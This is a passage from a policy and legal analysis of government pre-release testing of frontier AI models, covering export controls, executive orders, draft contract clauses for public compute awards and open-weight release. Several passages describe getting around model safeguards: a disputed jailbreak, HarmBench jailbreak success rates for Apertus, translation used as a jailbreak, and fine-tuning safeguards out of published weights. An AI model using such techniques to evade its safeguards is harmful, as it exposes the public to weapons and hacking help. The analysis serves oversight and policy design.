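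The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

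The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. BIS had previously sent similar letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

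Both grounds were weak. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that a user who prompts the model never sees its parameters or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released any technology to them. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

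The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Government testing therefore played a part in ending the restriction, but there is no sign that it led to the restriction in the first place. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Executive Order 14409, issued four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

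An institute that runs tests as a condition of compute access cannot promise on behalf of the whole government that the results will be used only as information. A company could sign a contract on those terms, receive a worrying report and then get a letter from another agency. The Atlantic Council article proposed that any emergency order should require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, go to congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. Rasser suggested a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour emergency review for specific threats that emerge later.

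Neither proposal gives a say to customers, who bore much of the disruption. Users in Britain lost access to both models because of a dispute between an American company and the US government. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee later cited the episode as an example of the risk of relying on allies for critical technology.

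### Proposals for a statutory power

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British system, three of which concern what happens after a test. Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no duty on developers to produce evidence of safety before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable. UK AISI would then remain the tester, and ministers or a regulator answering to them would hold any veto.

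The lack of an agreed definition of "unsafe" matters as much as the lack of a power to block models. Without that definition, a minister who could stop any "unsafe" model would face the same complaints of arbitrariness as the Commerce Department did. The committee also suggested a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Under that duty, a company that ignored a bad test result could face a penalty later, even if nobody had blocked its model.

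Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the scheme in *Certified Safe*, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers might find it hard to predict what would get a model blocked. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

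A draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October, would leave the decision to a judge. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The developer would get an independent hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June. But that standard is high, and a government lawyer would struggle to prove an imminent risk of 50 deaths from Kimi K3's one success on a simulated network.

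Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of dictating acceptable body counts. That is a little unfair, since, as Neely observed, a threshold for blocking a model need not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. He worried instead that companies tend to propose thresholds that they can meet themselves. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules goes less far because its evaluator could not block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out.

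Congress is also considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to CyberScoop, would let the federal cybersecurity agency CISA order frontier companies to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Those controls would help enforce a stop order against a model that runs on the company's own servers, but they wouldn't determine when to issue one.

### What a contract can do without a statute

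A government that supplies compute can penalize a developer for ignoring a test result without waiting for any of these laws or proving to a court that the model is dangerous. It can release an award in stages and hold back the last stage until the developer has dealt with the report. It can also require the developer to repay the value of the compute, or bar it from applying again for several years.

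How much these penalties matter depends on the developer. The start-up's 200,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI cost about £230,000. If a blocked launch would cost it £2 million, as assumed above, it would rather repay the £230,000 and release the model, in effect paying a fee to ignore the institute. A ban on future applications would seriously threaten a university laboratory that depends on public machines, but would matter little to a start-up that a larger company is about to buy.

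The programme could set a repayment higher than the value of the compute, though English law limits how much higher. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is an unenforceable penalty if the burden it puts on one party is out of all proportion to the other's legitimate interest. Preventing serious harm is a substantial interest, so a court might accept more than £230,000, though nobody can say in advance how much more.

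A contract can also give the government a veto by having the developer promise not to release a covered model without written clearance. If the developer broke the promise, the government could ask a court to stop the release, but the court might refuse. The clause should name the official who gives clearance and set a deadline for the decision. It should also treat silence after the deadline as consent, because otherwise an overworked institute could block a model by not replying.

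Financial penalties should apply to things the developer chooses to do, such as refusing the test, withholding information or releasing a model during an agreed delay, and not to the test score itself. If a bad score cost money, developers would have a reason to hide a model's abilities from the testers, and teams with risky projects would look for compute elsewhere.

### Limits under the US Constitution

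In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can demand in return for its help. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a group of law schools challenged a statute that withheld federal funds from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute. It reasoned that the statute regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, and that Congress could make access a condition of funding because it could have required access directly. A duty to let testers examine a model looks similar, since the developer remains free to disagree with them in public.

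The Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AID v. AOSI*, 2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two, holding that the government may decide which activities it funds but may not use that funding to control speech outside the programme. The condition affected all of an organisation's work, because an organisation cannot profess one belief in its funded work and another in the rest.

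How far this protects an AI developer depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Publishing a model's parameters resembles publishing code more closely than selling access to a chatbot does. If release is only conduct, *FAIR* suggests that courts could uphold a veto wherever Congress could have imposed one directly.

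If releasing a model is speech, the scope of the veto matters. A model-level veto covers only models that public compute helped to make, so the government could argue that it is defining its own programme. A developer-level veto would let an official block a model that the company trained entirely on its own machines, because the company had used a public machine for a few months. That is close to the leverage the Court rejected in *AID v. AOSI*. A duty to publish a statement agreeing with the institute's findings would be hard to defend even for a model trained wholly on public compute.

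A model-level veto might still count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof, act within a short fixed period and get a prompt decision from a court. Rasser's deadlines and judicial review come fairly close to meeting these requirements. The scheme in *Certified Safe* probably would not meet them, because it makes the developer prove the model is safe. An American drafter who wanted wide coverage could reduce the risk by requiring tests of all the developer's models above the threshold but limiting the veto to those made with public compute.

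## Turning voluntary testing agreements into contractual duties

A contractual penalty works only if a court can tell whether the developer broke its promise. Most promises AI companies have made about government testing are too vague for that, but they show what both sides will accept. A drafter can start with such a promise and replace its vague parts with terms a court could apply.

### What companies have promised

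OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release. The two sides would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement did not define "major" or mention a notice period, a minimum testing time or any consequence for a company that withheld a model.

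Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026, when officials were worried about the hacking skills of Anthropic's new Mythos model. CAISI would evaluate the companies' models before deployment and study their abilities and security risks. Insurance Journal reported that Microsoft's staff would work with government scientists to look for unexpected behaviour and build shared datasets and workflows for testing. Google declined to comment, and xAI did not immediately respond.

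In late September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation. Nobody announced a way to enforce it, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

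In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords held that an agreement between two paper companies was not legally binding because they had written that it was an "honourable pledge" and not a legal one. A testing condition has to avoid such wording. English and American courts also usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something for it, and the government's months of computing time clearly count.

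### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers and to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would use this measure to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

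Under that framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered. It could then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It could also help officials choose those partners, who would get early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

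These figures are maximums, so a company that provided access for only one afternoon would still be within the 30-day limit. Thirty calendar days contain only about 21 business days, barely enough for the 20 that the EU's code treats as appropriate for an outside evaluation. The order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

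Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, concluded that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. But section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's models. Section 3(c) would likewise not stop an agency with separate authority over land or computing from making testing a condition of access. WilmerHale wrote that the order's voluntary provisions "may well migrate" into contractual requirements.

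The White House said it had finished the framework by its August deadline, but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Companies outside the process had to rely on leaks. Sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either. They said models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

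Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works".

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as it explains in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them from the government's index:

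- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing named customers more than a month before the framework existed. A developer that joins a voluntary scheme like this can't learn from public documents what other developers agreed to, or whether officials treat it the same way as them.

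A testing condition could improve on voluntary agreements with little extra work. The University of Bristol already publishes the terms on which people use Isambard-AI, and a testing clause would be part of them. The institute could keep the test questions secret while letting every applicant read the same rules on notice, access and results.

### Where voluntary access has failed

Britain was the first to run into trouble with voluntary testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that the new British institute could test their models before release. By the following May, the institute had failed to get access to some of them, according to a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, writes that the committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused and publish their reasons.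 Naming them might have embarrassed some into cooperating, but the committee had nothing stronger to suggest in the short term because no one had broken a contract or a law.

In the second failure, the pressure came from another government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

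Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and offered it only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September, it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. Washington dropped the request in October.

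Testing a model in a fixed order can leave later testers no time before release. If the American review comes first and lasts until the day of release, the British institute gets the model at the same time as everyone else. Two years earlier, the American institute had planned to work with the British one on feedback to these same companies, an arrangement that could stop working without any party breaking a promise.

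### Rewriting the promise

Suppose a programme wants to turn the 2024 promise, access to major new models before release, into terms for the start-up with 200,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI. (Executive Order 14141 would have made signing a memorandum a duty but left its contents for later, so the drafter here has to write the contents.)

The drafter first needs to settle who should sign the contract. Users of Isambard-AI sign with the University of Bristol, so the government department that contains UK AISI would not be a party. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so, and the department could therefore enforce a start-up's duty to provide access to its model. But a contract can't impose duties on someone who hasn't agreed to it, so the start-up would have no contractual claim if UK AISI kept a copy of the model too long.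 The simplest solution is for the department to sign as well.

**Which model.** "Major" leaves the choice to the company, and the NSA's threshold leaves it to an official with a secret test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the same NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. A contract can use a published score instead:

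> "Covered Model" means a model that the Recipient trains or modifies with more than 70,000 GPU hours of the Allocated Compute and that scores above the published level in the Screening Tests. It includes later versions of that model. "Release" means giving the model or its parameters to anyone other than the Recipient, the Institute or a contractor that hosts the model for them.

The definition of release needs care because companies now launch models in stages. If "release" meant only a public launch, the start-up could sell the model to fifty selected customers for months before the institute saw it. The definition still lets the start-up use the model internally, which matters less for a small company than for a frontier one.

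**How much notice.** The contract needs a minimum where the executive order has a maximum:

> When training starts, the Recipient shall tell the Institute the expected completion date. The Recipient shall not Release a Covered Model until 20 business days after giving the Institute access to the version it plans to Release. If the Institute has not reported by then, the Recipient may Release the model.

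The 20 days run from the start of access, not from an email announcing a forthcoming model. The last sentence keeps a backlog at the institute from delaying the start-up, though some tests will be missed in a busy month. The drafter should also add a few days if the start-up changes the model substantially during the test. Otherwise, it could hand over a mild version and release a different one. Asking for a version close to release, as the White House did, reduces that problem but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

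**What access.** The frontier companies often give CAISI models with weakened safeguards, but as a favour. A contract would list each item, here at roughly the middle level of access that Charnock and colleagues described:

> Access means unlimited queries with the safety filters on or off; a version of the model not trained to refuse requests; next-word probabilities from the model and the ability to fine-tune it; the Recipient's own results from tests of the same risks; and a named engineer who will answer technical questions within two business days.

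A small developer may not have a version of its model that was never trained to refuse. It can save a copy before that stage of training at little cost, but it needs to be told to do so before training begins. The award letter is a good place for that instruction.

**Confidentiality.** This is where the developer needs binding terms most. The executive order promises "appropriate" confidentiality, but its section 5(c) creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose model leaked could not sue under the order. The security measures in the leaked framework would make a good clause:

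> The Institute shall keep the model and the Recipient's information in a secure environment, log everyone who uses them and delete its copies within 30 days of its report. It shall not disclose them except where the law requires.

The final exception, for disclosure under freedom of information law, is unavoidable because a contract cannot override that law, which in Britain applies to both the university and the department. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* identified public disclosure requests as one of the risks that make confidentiality terms critical to developers. The contract can require the institute to warn the developer of a request and let it argue for an exemption, such as those for trade secrets and information given in confidence. In the United States, the government has relied partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to withhold the framework documents.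 Congress let that law lapse in 2025 and then revived it only until 30 September 2026, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out in June. An American drafter therefore shouldn't make a five-year lease depend on it.

**Use of results.** WilmerHale advised companies to negotiate who would receive their information, since the recipients might include private operators of infrastructure as well as federal agencies. The clause could name them:

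> The Institute shall send its report to the Recipient and to the officials listed in Schedule A. It may publish a summary after giving the Recipient 10 business days to correct errors and identify trade secrets.

The department can promise this for itself but not for other agencies, so a shorter list is safer for the developer.

**The remedy.** A voluntary agreement has none beyond bad publicity. Repayment and bans on future awards are possible, within the limits that English law puts on penalties, but the programme should try something smaller first:

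> If the Recipient does not provide access on time and does not correct this within five business days of a written warning, the University may suspend the Recipient's remaining compute. If the Recipient Releases a Covered Model early, the Department may seek a court order and the Recipient shall repay the value of the award.

The start-up needs a remedy too. If the institute loses control of the model, the start-up may lose most of what it owns. The department could accept liability up to an agreed sum, perhaps a multiple of the award. If it refuses, a small firm has to trust the government's security with no promise of compensation if that security fails.

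The table shows how far the rewriting gets.

| Part | What a court could enforce | What still rests on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Testing of every model above the published score | Mentioning a worrying model that falls below it |
| Notice | No release for 20 business days | Sharing early versions, when problems are cheaper to fix |
| Access | Each item on the list | Pointing out odd behaviour that nobody asked about |
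| Confidentiality | Storage, logs and deletion | Testers' discretion about what they learned |
| Results | Who gets the report, and time to comment | The developer's response to it |
| Remedy | Suspension, repayment or a court order | Officials' willingness to use them |

The right-hand column contains some of the most useful cooperation. A contract can go a little further by requiring the developer to state that, to the best of its knowledge, its answers are complete. The institute would then have a claim if an engineer knew of a dangerous ability and left it out. But it would be hard to prove what the engineer knew, and the clause doesn't cover abilities the developer never noticed.

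These terms would have handled the refusals of 2024 fairly well, if the developers had wanted public compute. A company that withheld its model would have been in breach of contract, and the government would not have needed a committee to recommend naming it. The terms would have worked less well against the American request of 2026. The request was not a law, so in principle it would not have excused an American company from a British contract. But the company would probably have accepted a legal claim from a university rather than displease its own government.

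A legal order from Washington would be harder still to deal with. Under *Ralli Brothers* (1920), English courts generally won't enforce a duty that has become illegal where it has to be performed. If the American company had to send its model from a server in Virginia, an export ban could excuse the company. If the model was already on Isambard-AI, the rule might not apply, though the company would still face penalties at home. The drafter can reduce this problem by stating that only a binding legal prohibition excuses the developer, and that a model the developer cannot submit for testing does not qualify for further compute.

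### Whether duties would drive out candour

Officials who favour partnership with industry worry that binding terms would ruin it. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, warned against overregulation in October and urged closer collaboration. His office had asked the companies to withhold models from Britain weeks earlier.

The worry is reasonable, because once a missed deadline can cost a company money, its lawyers will want to read every message to the testers. They may tell the engineers to supply the five listed items and say nothing else. Microsoft's agreement to build shared datasets with CAISI depends on staff on both sides wanting to do the work, and no contract clause could make them do it well.

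But companies still faced pressure over voluntary testing in 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described the government's requested limits on GPT-5.6 as bad news. In July the administration approved a broad launch. Arnold & Porter noted that the executive order did not specify what would happen to a company that stayed out, which left room for agencies to create incentives to join.

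The think tank is a strong critic of this administration, and its word "licensing" goes further than the order's text. Still, its account changes how voluntary agreements compare with contractual duties. An engineer who fears an unwritten penalty has as much reason to be guarded as one who faces a written one, and possibly more, because nobody can tell him which answers are safe. Clear duties could therefore make engineers more candid than unwritten penalties do.

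A programme could also separate compulsory communication from voluntary communication. The contract would require a few things, such as handing over the model on time. The institute would promise not to use anything else an engineer chose to mention as evidence of a breach. The promise should not cover information about an imminent danger to the public, and it could not bind a court or another agency. It would at least remove the most obvious reason for an engineer to keep quiet about a strange result.

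### What existing signatories would gain

Signing a contract would give OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI land or compute and terms they currently lack, though they might object that they already let governments test their models and that a second agreement would only add duties. The contract above lets a company release its model on day 21, whereas the government has no binding deadline in a voluntary review. Companies would also benefit from a named list of recipients and a duty to delete copies. A company under pressure from one government could point to its contract with another, though the events of September 2026 suggest that this would be weak protection.

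The government gains certainty more than access from these five companies, and the gain may be small while relations are good. The objection doesn't apply to the start-up on Isambard-AI, which has never promised anyone a test.

A carelessly drafted contract could leave the government with weaker testing commitments than it already has. Commercial contracts often include a clause that replaces all earlier agreements between the parties on the same subject. If an existing memorandum covers all of a company's major models and the new contract covers only those made with public compute, the company could use such a clause to argue that the narrower duty had replaced the broader promise. The drafter can prevent this with one sentence stating that the contract does not reduce what the company has agreed to elsewhere.

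### Duplicates and gaps in existing law

A testing condition would partly overlap with the laws that already apply to frontier developers, and the amount of overlap would depend on the recipient's size.

| Law | Main duties that overlap | What a testing condition would add |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published risk framework; summaries of risk assessments at release; incident reports within 15 days | Government access to the model |
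| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Government access to the model |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | A test of each covered model before release |
| EU AI Act | Developers' own evaluations of models with systemic risk; the Commission's power to evaluate a model itself | A routine government test, including for smaller models |

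The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

For the start-up, the condition would almost entirely fill a gap in existing law. In New York and California, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up's 200,000 GPU hours come to about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the compute thresholds for California's law and for systemic risk under the AI Act. If it sold a language model in Europe, it would probably have to complete paperwork as a general-purpose model provider, but no law in the table would require anyone to test the model.

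A large company leasing federal land would repeat more work. It would already have written a risk framework for California and would soon have to write one for New York. If it sold its most capable models in Europe, it would also be running its own evaluations. The condition should let the company submit copies of those documents instead of writing new ones. The condition should also use an existing deadline for reporting incidents, since a fourth timetable wouldn't help anyone. President Trump's AI task force added to the confusion on 9 October by saying that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

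The overlap comes closest to duplication in Europe, where the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can do this to check compliance when it has insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risk, and it can request access through an API or to the source code. This power covers investigations, not routine tests before each release. If EuroHPC adopted a testing condition with the EU AI Office as the tester, the same officials would run the contractual tests and investigate under the Act. They might learn from a contractual test that a developer had broken the Act, so the contract should specify in advance whether they could use that finding.

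A contract that kept the whole test secret would conflict with SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose the role outside evaluators played. This is another reason for the exception in the confidentiality clause.

Under the same law, a large developer in California must follow the risk framework it publishes or face a civil penalty. A testing condition could therefore strengthen the developer's promise of government testing by requiring the developer to include it in that framework. If the developer then released a model without that testing, the state's attorney general could act without being a party to the contract or having supplied any compute. The developer may revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the contract would also have to bar it from removing the promise before the lease ended.

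## Open-weight models trained on public compute

The draft contract lets the start-up on Isambard-AI release its model after 20 business days, even if the institute has not reported. If a worrying report arrives in the sixth week, the start-up can add filters or withdraw the model as long as it only sells access from its own servers, but it is too late for either if it published the parameters in the fifth week.

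Many users of public compute want to publish their models' parameters, and some have to, because public funders often require open results. Drafters of the access conditions can require both testing and publication if the test comes first, but they have to decide how long publication can be delayed and what happens if a model does badly on the test.

### Openness as a condition of public help

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires free access to the papers it pays for. Its rule for research data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which lets a project withhold data for security or other reasons. Trained parameters aren't papers and don't clearly count as data, so universities could differ on whether to use this exception to withhold them.

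In the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four start-ups won a share of 8 million hours on two EuroHPC supercomputers to train language models. The Commission expected them either to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A winner whose model raised safety concerns could therefore have published its findings instead of releasing the model.

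South Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project leaves developers less room to withhold a model after a bad test. The science ministry supplies chips and data to competing national teams and eliminates some in each round. The five teams it chose in August 2025 had proposed to publish their models on terms that let other companies use them commercially, so a team that withheld its parameters after a bad test would be going back on part of its proposal.

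Openness was one reason researchers in Switzerland built the Apertus model. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer, prompted them to start the project. They wanted more control over a technology they expected to become important, and they wanted regions and institutions that could not afford to train a model to be able to reuse parts of theirs.

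### What the Apertus team tested

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich led the project with the national supercomputing centre, and released Apertus in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the models on 15 trillion tokens of text from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in the Alps supercomputer (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They published the parameters, the training code, scripts for preparing the data, and copies of the models saved partway through training.

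A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For the larger model, that gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same run on Isambard-AI would take about 4.4 million GPU hours, three times the largest open access award. The smaller model would take about 500,000, which fits within a single award from Sovereign AI. Both would easily exceed the 70,000-hour trigger for screening.

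The team ran five safety benchmarks, covering bias, toxic language and harmful requests. One of them, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with requests in eight areas, including biological weapons and cybercrime. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | All attempts | Direct requests | Jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
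| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Apertus usually refused plain requests, but more than a third of the jailbreaks worked. The team had not trained it to resist them, reasoning that anyone could reverse such training after downloading the model, so protection had to come from filters added by whoever runs it. The team filtered the training data instead, since a downloader can't recover what a model never learned. But the data filtering covered toxic text, personal information and content from websites whose owners had objected, and a safety institute would worry more about knowledge of weapons and hacking.

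Team members also questioned the models by hand on topics including weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release. The testing was weak in its coverage of languages. The multilingual safety benchmark covered 12, while the team had fine-tuned the models in 149, and translating a request can be an effective jailbreak.

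Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the benchmarks on the chat versions, which had been trained to refuse some requests. They also published the base models, which lacked that training, so a person who wanted harmful help could start from one of those. A government institute would probably have tested the base models. The team was also judging its own work. Its decision to publish still looks sound for a model of this ability, since people could already download stronger ones in 2025.

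### For and against publishing the parameters

Researchers want a model's parameters so that they can repeat experiments on the same version, because a company that serves a model from its own machines can change or retire it. With Apertus, they can also use copies saved during training to study when an ability appeared.

Openness also lets more people look for faults. The AI researcher Moez Draief told a House of Lords committee that relying on a few engineers in one part of the world to define safety would leave fewer chances to uncover problems. His argument is strongest for faults that people report when they find them, but someone who finds a way to use a model for hacking may keep it secret.

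Start-ups can build on an open model without paying its maker, and no foreign government can switch it off the way Washington in effect switched off Fable 5. The economic gain is harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CFG, cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP and that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run. CFG acknowledges that few studies look at advanced open-weight models. The figures support openness as a general policy, but they do not show that a one-month delay in releasing a model matters.

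One reason to test open-weight models before release is that developers lose control of them afterward. A developer that serves its own model can watch for misuse, block accounts or fix faults that testers missed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, pointed out that developers lose this control once they publish the parameters. Users can fine-tune the safeguards away, and the copies remain available as attackers' tools improve, so abilities that no tester can draw out now may be easy to draw out a year later. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, so each developer sets its own.

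Delaying a model's release by a few weeks takes away little of the benefit of openness, because other researchers can still replicate the results and the public gets the same model. The delay is more harmful to a start-up racing a competitor or a doctoral student whose funding is about to run out.

### How much risk a publicly trained model adds

Publishing a model gives attackers little if they can already download a better one. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

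The gap in general ability may be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) described most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese.

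Most models trained from scratch on a public machine will be well behind the best open-weight models. The largest open access award on Isambard-AI provides about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. If open-weight models are three to seven months behind the closed frontier, and a model trained on public compute is a year behind it, an equally capable open-weight model will already have been available for five to nine months. Publishing the model trained on public compute would then add very little risk.

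That reasoning fails for some projects. A developer who downloads Kimi K3 and uses a public machine to make it better at hacking starts at the open frontier, so any improvement advances that frontier. A weaker model can also matter if it is small. Hedlin noted that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, where no cloud company can notice what the user is doing. A model can also be the first to write convincing propaganda in a language that others handle badly, which is why the Apertus team tested for it. A frontier company using leased federal land could lead in every capability.

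Scientific models are the hardest to judge because none of these estimates covers them. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, submitted for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Heim and Anderljung (2022) warned that someone could repurpose a drug discovery tool to design toxic substances. They added that the best protein-folding models need much less compute than the best language models. A university group could therefore produce the strongest open model in such a field with an ordinary compute award.

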